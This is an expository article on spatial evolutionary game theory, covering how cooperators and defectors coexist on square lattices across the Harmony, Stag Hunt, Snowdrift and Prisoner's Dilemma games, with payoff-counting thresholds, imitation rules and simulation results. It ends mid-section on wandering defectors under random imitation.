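# Coexistence of Cooperators and Defectors on Lattices, from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma

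## The games, the lattice and what happens without space

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy successful members or reproduce in proportion to their own success. In spatial versions, players occupy fixed sites on a lattice, usually a square grid, and interact only with their neighbours. Each player cooperates or defects, adds up its payoffs, and may then copy a neighbour who earned more. The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May began this research in 1992 with computer simulations in which cooperators survived on a grid, under payoffs for which they would die out if everyone interacted with everyone else.

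The outcome depends mainly on the temptation to defect, which is the payoff a defector earns against a cooperator. On the lattice, cooperators take over when the temptation is low, defectors take over when it is high, and both can persist in between. This coexistence is surprising because in a population without spatial structure, a single value of the temptation separates takeover by cooperators from takeover by defectors.

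### Four games from two numbers

The game has two players and two moves. Two cooperators receive the reward R each, and two defectors the punishment P. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, changes nobody's preference between the moves, so nothing is lost by setting R = 1 and P = 0:

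| A player's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | S |
| Defect | T | 0 |

Much of the physics literature writes b in place of T.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that two tensions can undermine mutual cooperation here. When T is above 1, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. When S is below 0, a player who cooperates risks being worse off than under mutual defection. Each tension is either present or absent, which gives four games, one in each quarter of the T–S plane around the point T = 1, S = 0.

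| Game | T | S | Best reply | Long-run outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | cooperate | all cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | below 1 | below 0 | match the other player | all cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | above 0 | do the opposite | a stable mixture |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | defect | all defect |

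In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Snowdrift is named after two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a drift. Each would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove. In Harmony, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

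The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. A hunter who stays at his post helps to bring down a stag if the others stay too, while a hunter who chases a passing hare gets food whatever the others do. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, Szabó and Fáth assign a payoff of 3 to each of two stag hunters, 0 to a lone stag hunter, 2 to a hare hunter whose partner went after the stag, and 1 to each of two hare hunters. Subtracting 1 and halving turns these into R = 1, S = -0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict Nash equilibria, so a player who departs from either one alone ends up worse off.

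Mutual cooperation is the better equilibrium for both players, but cooperating is not always the safer choice. If a player treats the other's two moves as equally likely, cooperation earns (1 + S)/2 on average and defection earns T/2. Game theorists call the strategy with the higher average risk-dominant, so cooperation is risk-dominant when 1 + S exceeds T. The hunters above are exactly on the boundary, since both moves earn them 0.25 on average.

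Szabó and Fáth also discuss a harsher stag hunt, in which the payoffs are 5 for each of two stag hunters, 0 for a lone stag hunter, 3 for a hare hunter facing a stag hunter and 4 for each of two hare hunters. Hunting hares is now the safer choice, since it earns an average of 3.5 against an opponent equally likely to hunt either animal, while hunting stags earns 2.5. Stag hunting earns more only when over two thirds of the population already hunt stags. If players choose best replies but occasionally make mistakes, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hares, because two thirds of the players would have to err to switch it from hares to stags, and only one third to switch it back.

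### The population without space

Now let the population be very large and well mixed, so that everyone plays with everyone, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns f_C = x + (1 - x)S on average and a defector f_D = xT. Under the replicator equation, the standard model for this case, the share of cooperators grows or shrinks with their advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(f_C - f_D) = x(1 - x)[S - (S + T - 1)x]

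Nothing changes at x = 0 or x = 1, since one strategy is missing there. A third resting point exists where both strategies earn the same:

x_e = S/(S + T - 1)

This point lies strictly between 0 and 1 only in the Stag Hunt, where it is unstable, and in Snowdrift, where it is stable. For Rousseau's hunters, with S = -0.5 and T = 0.5, the square bracket becomes x - 0.5, so x_e = 0.5. At x = 0.6 cooperators earn 0.4 and defectors 0.3, and the lead widens as cooperators spread. At x = 0.4 cooperators earn 0.1 and defectors 0.2, so cooperators die out. The starting share of cooperators therefore determines which strategy takes over. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, calls the Stag Hunt quarter of the plane the region of bistability. In the Stag Hunt, x_e is below one half exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant.

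A Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5 also has x_e = 0.5, but the bracket is now 0.5 - x. The rarer strategy therefore earns more, and the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors from any mixed start, so coexistence in Snowdrift doesn't require a lattice. In the other three games, a well-mixed population always ends up uniform unless it starts exactly at the Stag Hunt's unstable equilibrium.

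### The line S = 0 and its misleading label

Many lattice studies vary only one number. They keep S = P = 0 and change T, which moves the game along the horizontal line through the point where the four quarters meet. On this line a cooperator earns x and a defector Tx, and the replicator equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x²(1 - x)(1 - T)

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on T. If T < 1, cooperators take over from any positive initial share, and if T > 1, defectors do. At T = 1, both earn the same at every x, so the shares don't change. This jump from full cooperation to full defection at T = 1 is the baseline for the lattice results.

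The part of the line above T = 1 is called the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. It is weak because a player facing a defector earns 0 with either move, so defection is strictly better only against cooperators. Szabó and Fáth report that on a lattice this version behaves qualitatively like a Prisoner's Dilemma with S slightly below 0, which is the usual justification for dropping S as a parameter.

The naming is less accurate below T = 1. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009) introduces the Stag Hunt as the game with R above T, in which matching the partner gives the highest payoff. It then holds S at 0, varies T from 0 to 2, and calls the part below 1 "the SH region". But when S = 0, both strategies earn 0 against a defector, so matching a defector has no advantage. Cooperation weakly dominates because it still does strictly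 better against a cooperator. All-defect remains a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, and in a well-mixed population any cooperators at all are enough to overturn it. The game therefore lacks the bistability that makes a Stag Hunt a coordination problem, and this range of T lies on the border between the Stag Hunt and Harmony.

In a well-mixed population at T = 0.9, lowering S from 0 to -0.01 creates a threshold at x_e = 0.09, the share of cooperators below which defection takes over. Most simulations start with equal numbers of both strategies, and from there a well-mixed population would reach full cooperation at either value of S. Starting with 5% cooperators, it would do so only at S = 0. Results from the S = 0 line should therefore be applied to the Stag Hunt only with care, and they cannot show how a lattice affects a population that has to coordinate.

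On the border, the factor x² also makes cooperators spread slowly while they are rare, because they mostly meet defectors and have no advantage against them. With T = 0.9, cooperators who start at 1% need about 1,030 units of time to reach one half when S = 0, compared with about 46 when S = 0.1, just inside Harmony.

Other paths pass through the same meeting point. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) let a cooperator pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. After rescaling, T = 1 + r and S = -r, where r = c/(b - c) is the cost divided by the net benefit. The well-mixed population again switches abruptly, at r = 0. But this path runs diagonally from Harmony straight into the Prisoner's Dilemma without entering the Stag Hunt, so a threshold measured on one path can't simply be carried over to the other.

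### Players on a grid

On a square lattice each player occupies one site and plays the same move against all its neighbours. There are two common neighbourhoods. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four nearest sites, and the Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal ones, so that it covers the squares a chess king can reach. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the grid, which gives every player the same number of neighbours, z. A player's payoff is the sum over its games. If n of its neighbours cooperate, then

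U_C = n + (z - n)S for a cooperator, and U_D = nT for a defector.

Some models, including the best-known one, by Nowak and May, also have each player play against itself. This self-interaction adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. It is easy to overlook in a description of methods, but it raises thresholds, so two studies of the same game may disagree only because one includes it.

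Under synchronous updating, all players play and then revise their strategies at the same time, as in a species with separate generations. Under asynchronous updating, the simulation picks players at random to revise one at a time, so each player responds to any changes made before its turn. The usual unit of time is then the Monte Carlo step, in which each player gets one chance to revise on average.

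### Rules for copying

Nowak and May used the imitate-the-best rule, under which each player compares its own payoff with its neighbours' and takes the strategy of the highest earner. Other authors call this rule unconditional imitation or "best takes over". In Segovia-Martin's *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), a player switches only if its best neighbour has earned strictly more than it has. The rule involves no chance, so the starting pattern determines the whole future. Hauert notes that a player's next move depends on 13 sites when each player has four neighbours and on 25 when each has eight, because the neighbours' payoffs depend on their own neighbours.

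Pairwise imitation is random. A simulation picks a player i and one of its neighbours j, works out both payoffs, and lets i copy j with probability

W = 1/(1 + exp[(U_i - U_j)/K])

The parameter K sets the level of noise, which Szolnoki and colleagues interpret broadly as fluctuating payoffs, a changing environment, decision errors or individual freedom. At K = 0.4, a player copies a neighbour who has earned 1 more with probability 0.92 and one who has earned 1 less with probability 0.08. At K = 10, these probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. When the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half at any noise level. K has the same units as the payoffs, so doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving K, and a quoted value of K means little without the payoff scale, here R = 1 and P = 0. Roca and colleagues call this copying rule the Fermi rule and use the inverse of K, the intensity of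 selection.

Under the replicator rule, a player also picks one neighbour at random, but copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Roca and colleagues divide this difference by its largest possible value to keep the probability between 0 and 1. With four neighbours, S = 0 and T = 1.05, the divisor is 4.2. In a large population where all players are neighbours, the rule reproduces the replicator equation. Hauert's "imitate the better" rule uses the same idea. Hauert also tests a proportional rule, under which a player copies a member of its neighbourhood, possibly itself, with probability proportional to that member's score, so it sometimes copies a lower earner.

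For the switch at T = 1 the choice among these rules makes no difference as long as the population is well mixed. Szabó and Fáth derive the mean-field equation for pairwise imitation, that is, the equation for players who meet at random:

dx/dt = x(1 - x) tanh[(U_C - U_D)/2K]

The hyperbolic tangent always has the same sign as its argument, so without spatial structure, the noise K slows the takeover but doesn't change which strategy wins. Any effect of K on the outcome in a lattice model must therefore come from the lattice.

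The logit rule involves no copying. A player compares what each move would earn against its neighbours' current strategies, and cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp[(U_C' - U_D')/K]), where U_D' is the payoff from cooperating and U_C' is the payoff from defecting.

A player is more likely to cooperate the more it would gain by doing so, whatever its neighbours have earned, so a player surrounded by defectors can become a cooperator. Physicists favour the rule because, for a large class of games, it coincides with a standard model of magnets, with K as the temperature.

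### Absorbing states and phase diagrams

Players who only copy others can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so all-cooperate and all-defect are absorbing states, which the dynamics cannot leave. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) attributes this property to every kind of imitation rule. Under imitation, players can change strategy only where cooperators and defectors are neighbours. The logit rule has no absorbing states, and neither does a copying rule with occasional random mutations. Under either of these, the presence of both strategies is only weak evidence that they can coexist, because chance keeps reintroducing the losing one.

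Absorbing states also complicate the meaning of coexistence. Under pairwise imitation on a finite grid, chance will eventually eliminate one of the strategies. The time this takes grows very rapidly with the size of the grid, and Szolnoki and colleagues warn that small systems can quickly fall into an absorbing state at payoffs where a large one would stay mixed. For random rules, coexistence is therefore a claim about large lattices, and a simulation supports it only if the grid is big enough. Under imitate-the-best, a mixed pattern can last for ever even on a small grid, either frozen or cycling between a few configurations.

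A phase diagram maps these long-run outcomes. Its axes are parameters of the model, and its lines separate the regions, or phases, in which only cooperators remain, only defectors remain, or both survive. The axes in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* are noise and temptation. Other diagrams cover the T–S plane at a fixed noise level. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, uses the same plane to show instead whether small disturbances of the pattern die away or spread.

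In a well-mixed population, every player faces the same share of cooperators, x. On the S = 0 line, a cooperator earns x and a defector earns Tx, so the advantage switches from cooperators to defectors at T = 1. On a grid, players have different surroundings. With four neighbours each, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, which is more than the 2T earned by a defector with two cooperating neighbours as long as T is below 1.5. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4T, which is more than 3 once T exceeds 0.75. Either strategy can therefore win locally on both sides of T = 1, so the single switch at that value does not carry over to the grid.

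## Counting payoffs on deterministic lattices

Under imitate-the-best, only the ranking of payoffs matters. With S = P = 0, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n and a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns mT, so their ranking flips only at T = n/m. Since n and m are whole numbers no larger than the number of neighbours, rankings can change at only a few values of T. With four neighbours, the only such values between 1 and 2 are 4/3 and 3/2. With eight neighbours there are ten, from 8/7 to 7/4.

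Changing T between one fraction and the next has no effect, so the same starting pattern always passes through the same sequence of later patterns. In Segovia-Martin's simulations with eight neighbours, for example, the average share of cooperators is identical to every reported digit at T = 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 1.95, which all lie between 7/4 and 2, and it changes at T = 2.

### A lone defector

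Take a grid of cooperators with a single defector, four neighbours each, S = 0 and no self-interaction. The defector earns 4T. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours left and earns 3. The cooperators one step further out have only cooperating neighbours and earn 4. The outcome depends on where 4T falls:

- Below T = 3/4, the defector earns less than 3, so it copies a neighbour and the grid becomes uniform.
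- Between T = 3/4 and T = 1, the defector earns more than 3 and has nobody better to copy. Its neighbours see its 4T, but they also see cooperators earning 4, so they go on cooperating. The pattern is frozen.
- Above T = 1, the defector earns more than anyone else, and all four neighbours copy it.

Frozen coexistence is therefore possible below the dilemma threshold. At T = 0.9 the defector earns 3.6 and would earn 4 if it cooperated. It keeps defecting because it compares its payoff only with those of its neighbours, which its own defection holds down to 3. In a well-mixed population defectors die out at this temptation, so here the lattice allows them to survive.

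If S is not 0, the neighbours earn 3 + S, and the frozen range runs from T = (3 + S)/4 to T = 1. The range widens as S falls into the Stag Hunt quarter, and at S = -0.5 it begins at T = 0.625.

When T is between 1 and 4/3, a lone defector converts its four neighbours and then the spread stops. After one step the defectors form a cross of five sites, whose centre earns 0 and whose arms earn 3T each. Each cooperator next to an arm also has a cooperating neighbour that earns 4, so it keeps cooperating as long as 3T is below 4.

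With eight neighbours the frozen range is narrower, from T = 7/8 to T = 1, as Szabó and Fáth report. Just above T = 1 the defector blinks. Its eight neighbours copy it, but the resulting 3×3 block of defectors earns too little to last and shrinks back to a single site, and this cycle repeats for values of T up to 7/5. Self-interaction moves the frozen range from entirely below the dilemma threshold, T = 1, to entirely above it. The defector's neighbours then earn 8 and the cooperators beyond them 9, so a lone defector stays frozen between T = 1 and T = 9/8.

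### Five regimes with four neighbours

A random start contains many defectors in many surroundings, so a fuller account has to compare payoffs all along the border between the two strategies. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this for four neighbours, synchronous updating and imitate-the-best. They fixed R = 3 and S = 0 and varied T and P. Rescaled to R = 1 and P = 0, their conditions become:

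| Regime | Conditions | Long-run pattern | T on the S = 0 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3T < 4, 2T < 3 + S, T < 2 + 2S | large domains of cooperators, who form a majority | 1 to 4/3 |
| B | 3T > 4, 2T < 3 + S, T < 2 + 2S | domains that keep growing and breaking up; cooperators form a minority | 4/3 to 3/2 |
| C | 2T < 4 < 3T, T < 3 + S < 2T | small, separate clusters of cooperators | 3/2 to 2 |
| D | all other cases with T < 4 | defectors take over, unless the border is perfectly straight | none |
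| E | T > 4 | defectors take over from any start | none |

The last two regimes are missing from the S = 0 line because Schweitzer and colleagues follow the common convention that mutual cooperation must yield a higher total payoff than one player exploiting the other. When S = 0, this convention keeps T below 2.

Cooperators are the majority when 3T < 4, and the lattice is chaotic when 3T > 4. A defector on the border with three cooperating neighbours earns 3T, more than any cooperator it touches. Those cooperators still keep cooperating if they also touch an interior cooperator, which has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4. In the paper's phrase, the interior cooperator "backs" them. Above T = 4/3, the defector earns more than the interior cooperator, so defectors cut into cooperating domains wherever the border is jagged enough to give them three cooperating neighbours. Cooperators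 still advance elsewhere, so the pattern never settles.

Schweitzer and colleagues ran simulations on a 40×40 grid that began with a single 3×3 block of cooperators. At T = 1.2 and S = -0.2, in regime A, the block grew to about 52% of the grid and stopped. At T = 1.36 and the same S, in regime B, it grew and split into pieces, which then grew and split again. At T = 1.75 and S = -0.5, in regime C, it gained four cooperators and stopped at thirteen. It gained four because the cooperator in the middle of each side earned 2.5, enough to convert the defector facing it, who earned 1.75, while the corner cooperators earned only 1 and converted nobody.

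Regime A always ended with a cooperating majority from random starts with 50%, 75% or 90% cooperators. In regime C, the number of surviving clusters depended on the start, because a defector between two nearby clusters can have four cooperating neighbours, in which case it invades both. The textbook Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which rescale to T = 2 and S = -0.5, lie exactly on the border between regimes C and D. Cooperators died out there from random starts.

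### Payoff balances across the whole plane

Schweitzer's analysis stops at the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Aydogmus, in July 2026, extended the method to all four games, again with four neighbours, using the coordinates u = T - 1 and v = S. Each line on this plane marks where a particular cooperator and a particular defector earn the same:

| Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Line | T where S = 0 | Mechanism given |
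|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + S | 4T | v = 4u + 1 | 3/4 | a lone defector invades |
| 4S | T | v = (u + 1)/4 | 0 | a lone cooperator invades |
| 1 + 3S | T | v = u/3 | 1 | a pair of cooperators grows |
| 2 + 2S | 2T | v = u | 1 | stripes are in balance |
| 3 + S | 2T | v = 2u - 1 | 3/2 | a cooperator juts out from a stripe |
| 2 + 2S | T | v = (u - 1)/2 | 2 | a defector juts out from a stripe |
| 1 + 3S | 3T | v = u + 2/3 | 1/3 | a slanted border gives way |
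| 4 | 3T | u = 1/3 | 4/3 | the core of a cluster erodes |

The fifth, sixth and eighth rows contain the three comparisons that define regimes A and B. The line v = u is the same as S = T - 1, which also matters for moving fronts in the Stag Hunt.

To find out where the dynamics are chaotic, Aydogmus ran pairs of grids that began almost alike, with a few sites flipped in one of them. Two measurements classify each point of the plane. The Derrida slope is the average number of differing sites after one step for each site flipped, so a slope above 1 means that small differences grow. The long-run Hamming distance is the share of sites where the two grids still differ much later. Together they give four regimes:

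- **Ordered:** small differences shrink, and the grids end up alike.
- **Transient chaos:** differences grow at first but later vanish.
- **Sustained chaos:** differences grow and never vanish.
- **Subcritical chaos:** very small differences shrink, but larger ones last indefinitely.

The simulations used 50×50 grids with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators at the start and 30 starts for each point of the plane. The starting share strongly affected where small differences began to grow. At 80% the boundary followed v = 4u + 1, while at 50% differences grew in a band across much of Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt. The region of lasting chaos depended much less on the starting share. At all three shares it lay to the right of u = 1/3, above v = 2u - 1 up to u = 0.6 and above v = u/3 from there on. On the S = 0 line, this region covers T between 4/3 and 3/2, which is exactly regime B.

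Within the Prisoner's Dilemma, these boundaries and the conditions for regime B also enclose the same small triangle, with corners at (T, S) = (4/3, 0), (3/2, 0) and (4/3, -1/3). Schweitzer and colleagues had already identified payoff-balance lines with the edges of chaos in this quarter of the plane, although Aydogmus presents the identification as new. The newer work adds the other three games and the finding that chaos in the triangle is subcritical when only 20% of players cooperate at the start. It also implies that no lasting chaos occurs below T = 4/3. In the Stag Hunt, two slightly different grids may become more different for a while, but they end up alike again.

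Two of the stated mechanisms don't follow from the copying rule, although the threshold lines are useful. The line at u = 1/3 must depend on the border cooperator, which touches both a defector earning 3T and an interior cooperator earning 4, and copies whichever earns more. This is the failure of backing described above. It gives the same threshold as the stated explanation, in which the interior cooperator defects at the next update because the defector outscores it. But a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours has no defector to copy.

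The line v = 4u + 1 raises a different difficulty, because it compares the lone defector only with its direct neighbours. Crossing it saves the defector from conversion, but the defector converts its neighbours only when it also outscores the cooperators behind them, which requires T above 1 for any S up to 1. In a uniform grid of cooperators, the Derrida slope is 0 where the flipped site reverts, 1 where the defector stays frozen and 5 where it takes its four neighbours. The slope therefore first reaches 1 at v = 4u + 1, even though the defector does not spread there. That may be why the simulated boundary follows this line at a starting share of 80%, where most of the grid cooperates.

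The explanation of why different lines apply at different starting shares is also less well supported than the lines themselves. It assumes that, among the local patterns common at a given starting share, the first to lose stability sets the boundary. Aydogmus calls this a heuristic estimate and does not count how often each pattern occurs. With eight lines to choose from, a good match with a simulated boundary is weaker evidence than it would be with one or two.

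### Nowak and May's chaos

Nowak and May mostly used eight neighbours and self-interaction, so each player collected payoffs from nine games. They observed persistent chaos for T between 9/5 and 2, with cooperators holding a share close to 12 ln 2 - 8, or about 0.318, according to Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021), in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games*. Without self-interaction the chaotic range moves down to between 8/5 and 5/3 and becomes much narrower, and the share is about 0.3. (Aydogmus describes the original model as collecting payoffs from four neighbours only, but a threshold at 9/5 needs a player who can earn 9.)

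Both ends of the range come from counting cooperating neighbours. Without self-interaction, a cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector facing it has three and earns 3T. Cooperators therefore advance along straight borders when T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, which is more than even an interior cooperator's 8 when T exceeds 8/5. Between these two values, cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors advance at corners. With self-interaction, the border cooperator earns 6 and the interior cooperator earns 9, so the thresholds become 2 and 9/5.

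Szabó and Fáth report that in this range the balance between the two kinds of invasion determines the average share of cooperators, almost regardless of the starting state. Antonov and colleagues distinguish chaotic from frozen coexistence by the fraction of players who never change strategy after the share has settled. Many players never change in a frozen pattern, whereas in the chaotic range every player eventually does, although the overall share stays nearly constant.

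The same authors also ran an experiment that, in effect, tests the counting argument. They added a term to every payoff, equivalent to one more game against an average member of the population. If f is the current share of cooperators, a cooperator's payoff rises by f and a defector's by Tf. Payoffs are then no longer whole-number multiples of 1 and T, and the ranking of a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours and a defector with m flips at

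T = (n + f)/(m + f)

On 400×400 grids, between T = 3/2 and T = 5/3, the share of cooperators in the original game changed only in jumps, at 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3. With the extra term it varied continuously, falling from 0.74 at T = 1.522 to 0.3 at T = 1.566, staying level, and then dropping again from T = 1.606. The two sloping stretches followed the formula with n = 8, m = 5 (the corner) and with n = 5, m = 3 (the straight edge). The experiment therefore confirms that these two comparisons control this part of the curve and that the jumps in the original game come from whole-number counts.

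### Blocks and filaments

In a 3×3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the center cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The highest-earning defectors face the middle of a side and earn 3T.

Below T = 5/3 these defectors earn less than 5, so they convert and the block grows. Below T = 3/2 it becomes a full 5×5 square in one step, and between 3/2 and 5/3 it becomes the same square without its four corners. From 5/3 to 8/3 the outside defectors earn at least as much as the cooperators they touch, so they keep defecting. The block's eight outer members also keep cooperating, because they all touch the interior member, which earns 8, more than the defectors' maximum of 3T. Above 8/3 the block erodes. A 2×2 block has no interior member to protect it in this way.

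Surviving cooperator clusters tend to be rectangles at high temptation because slanted borders fill in. A defector on a diagonal border also earns 3T, but it touches a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours, so it becomes a cooperator as long as T is below 7/3. The border moves in this way until its edges are straight.

For other values of S, the cooperators on a straight border earn 5 + 3S, so the border advances when T < S + 5/3. EvoLudo, Hauert's website on evolutionary games, gives the same formula as a rough limit on when clusters of cooperators survive under a deterministic rule. An isolated block can survive well beyond this limit but can't grow there.

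Segovia-Martin measured in January 2026 how often such patterns actually appear. The simulations used a 100×100 grid with eight neighbours, no self-interaction and half the players cooperating at random to begin with. They ran for 100 steps, with 1,000 runs at each value of T:

| T | Average share of cooperators | Stable clusters per run | Unstable clusters per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
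| 1.05 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0 | 61 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0 | 65 |
| 1.67 | 0.00022 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0 |

Even at T = 1, defectors kept over 5% of the grid, largely in filaments one site wide between domains of cooperators. A defector in the middle of a straight filament has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6T, while the cooperators beside it earn 5 and the cooperators one step further out earn 8. An unbroken filament therefore does not change for T between 5/6 and 4/3. Above 4/3, the cooperators beside it begin to defect, which fits the thicker filaments Segovia-Martin found at T = 1.4.

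When T is below 1, the last defector at each end of a filament earns 7T and touches a cooperator earning 7, so it becomes a cooperator and the filament loses one site at each end. For T between 7/8 and 1, an isolated filament with an odd number of sites shrinks to a single frozen defector, and one with an even number disappears.

The average share is a poor guide to the kind of coexistence, as the first two rows of the table show. Between T = 1.00 and T = 1.05 it falls by less than one percentage point, but the large cooperating cluster changes from frozen in most runs to frozen in almost none. The lone-defector calculation predicts this change, because lone defectors begin to blink as soon as T exceeds 1.

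### Is the collapse near T = 5/3 kinetic?

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse kinetic, meaning that cooperation falls because too few clusters form and grow, even though the toughest clusters remain viable. He argues that rectangular blocks can still expand at T = 1.65, but nearly all other shapes no longer expand at that value. With far fewer seeds, the domains fail to merge in the time available. Segovia-Martin adds that the edge of a block advances at speed 5 - 3T, which shrinks towards zero as T approaches 5/3.

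Under imitate-the-best, the curve has two steps, at T = 8/5 and T = 5/3, rather than a gradual decline. Only the sign of 5 - 3T matters, so a block grows exactly as fast at T = 1.66 as at T = 1.61, and the simulations give identical figures for T = 1.65 and T = 1.66. The value at T = 1.60 falls exactly on the 8/5 step, where a defector with five cooperating neighbours ties with an interior cooperator.

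These two steps need different explanations. At 8/5 blocks keep growing, as the kinetic account requires, but Nowak and May's chaos also begins there when players don't play themselves. No cluster is stable in a chaotic pattern, so we would expect 65 unstable clusters and no stable ones even after growth is complete. Antonov and colleagues, whose runs started with 90% cooperators and lasted over 10,000 steps, found a cooperator share of about 0.3 at 8/5. The average after 100 steps was lower, at 0.21, and results varied widely between runs. That average probably includes some grids that cooperators were still filling and some where they had died out. Slow growth would then explain the gap between 0.21 and 0.3, but not the fall from 0.88.

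At T = 5/3, by contrast, blocks stop growing, and the share drops by a factor of about a thousand. A block can still survive, but few do. A random start on this grid contains about 20 3×3 squares of cooperators, since each of the 10,000 possible positions has a 1 in 512 chance of holding one. Yet only 0.23 clusters per run survived at T = 1.67, so at least three quarters of the runs ended with no cooperators. Blocks fail because of stray cooperators nearby. A defector facing the middle of a side already has three neighbours in the block, and two stray cooperators as neighbours raise its payoff to 5T, or 8.35, which is more than the interior member of the block earns.

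### Starting patterns and noise

Counting payoffs is enough to work out whether a given block grows, freezes or erodes, but not how many blocks a random start produces or how they affect one another. Outside the chaotic range, the final share of cooperators depends on the initial share. Szabó and Fáth varied the initial share on grids of a million sites and found that repeated runs differed much more when cooperators were scarce at the start, because compact groups of cooperators were then very rare.

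Cooperation levels can also differ between networks with the same fractions. Segovia-Martin repeated the simulations on a random network in which each player still has eight neighbours, but those neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. The possible payoffs, and hence the fractions, are the same as on the grid. Between T = 1.10 and T = 1.15, where the only fraction is 8/7, cooperation fell from 0.92 to 0.64 on the random network but only from 0.94 to 0.88 on the grid. At T = 1.80, the random network had more cooperators than the grid, about 0.4% compared with 0.005%.

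The survivors on the network were mostly stars, each made up of a cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours. The centre earns 8 and touches every other member, which protects the star in the same way as a 3×3 block. Segovia-Martin attributes the early fall to defectors that have stray cooperators nearby and prevent stars from completing. However, the example given fails because, at T = 1.6, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 3.2, while a star's centre with five cooperating neighbours earns 5, so the defector would switch to cooperating.

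These calculations also cannot show whether a pattern survives when updating involves chance. Szabó and Fáth report that frozen and blinking patterns disappear under asynchronous pairwise imitation, and the population then becomes uniform or settles into a mixture that doesn't depend on the starting arrangement. EvoLudo reports that noise tends to shrink the range of payoffs in which clusters of cooperators survive, though researchers dispute how much synchronous updating itself contributes. Even a frozen lone defector can spread if its neighbours each compare themselves with only one randomly chosen player. A neighbour may pick the defector rather than a cooperator earning 4, and copy it even though T is below 1.

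## Simulations with random imitation and two critical temptations

Under pairwise imitation on the S = 0 line, cooperators take over a large grid when the temptation T is below a lower critical value, T_c1, and defectors take over when it is above an upper one, T_c2. Between these values both strategies survive, in proportions that depend on T and the noise K. A well-mixed population instead switches directly from cooperation to defection at T = 1.

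Szabó and Tőke (1998) found both thresholds by simulation in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Their players had four neighbours each and, as in Nowak and May's model, also played against themselves. The grids were 200 to 1,000 sites wide and started from a random mixture of cooperators and defectors. Players revised their strategies one at a time by pairwise imitation. At noise K = 0.5, T_c1 was 1.2687 and T_c2 was 1.6644, and the share of cooperators fell smoothly as T increased. At K = 0.1, T_c2 was higher, at 1.8472, and the share fell in rounded steps near T = 4/3 and 3/2, where payoff rankings change.

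In this model, cooperators and defectors coexist only above T = 1, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without self-interaction, the coexistence interval shifts to lower T. For K = 0.4 and four neighbours, Szabó and Fáth give T_c1 = 0.9520 and T_c2 = 1.0728.

| Four neighbours, S = 0 | K | T_c1 | T_c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-interaction | 0.5 | 1.2687 | 1.6644 |
| Without self-interaction | 0.4 | 0.9520 | 1.0728 |

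The second interval is only 0.12 wide, and two fifths of it lies below T = 1. In that part, defectors survive on the lattice at temptations where they would die out in a well-mixed population. Above T = 1, the same is true of cooperators. Szabó and Fáth mention T_c1 but set it aside because it lies outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* likewise covers only temptations above 1, so the literature covers the upper threshold much more fully than the lower one.

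### Wandering defectors

The behaviour at T_c1 depends on what happens to a few defectors on a grid of cooperators. Without self-interaction, a lone defector earns 4T and each of its neighbours earns 3. Above T = 3/4 the defector earns more, so a neighbour that compares itself with the defector will probably copy it, even where imitate-the-best would leave the pattern unchanged.

The original defector and the new one now have only three cooperating neighbours each, so each earns 3T, while the six cooperators around them still earn 3. When T < 1, a defector in the pair is therefore more likely to copy a cooperator than a cooperator is to copy it. One of the two soon switches to cooperation, and it may be either one. If the original defector switches, the remaining defector is one site away from where the original was. As this repeats, the defector wanders at random across the grid.

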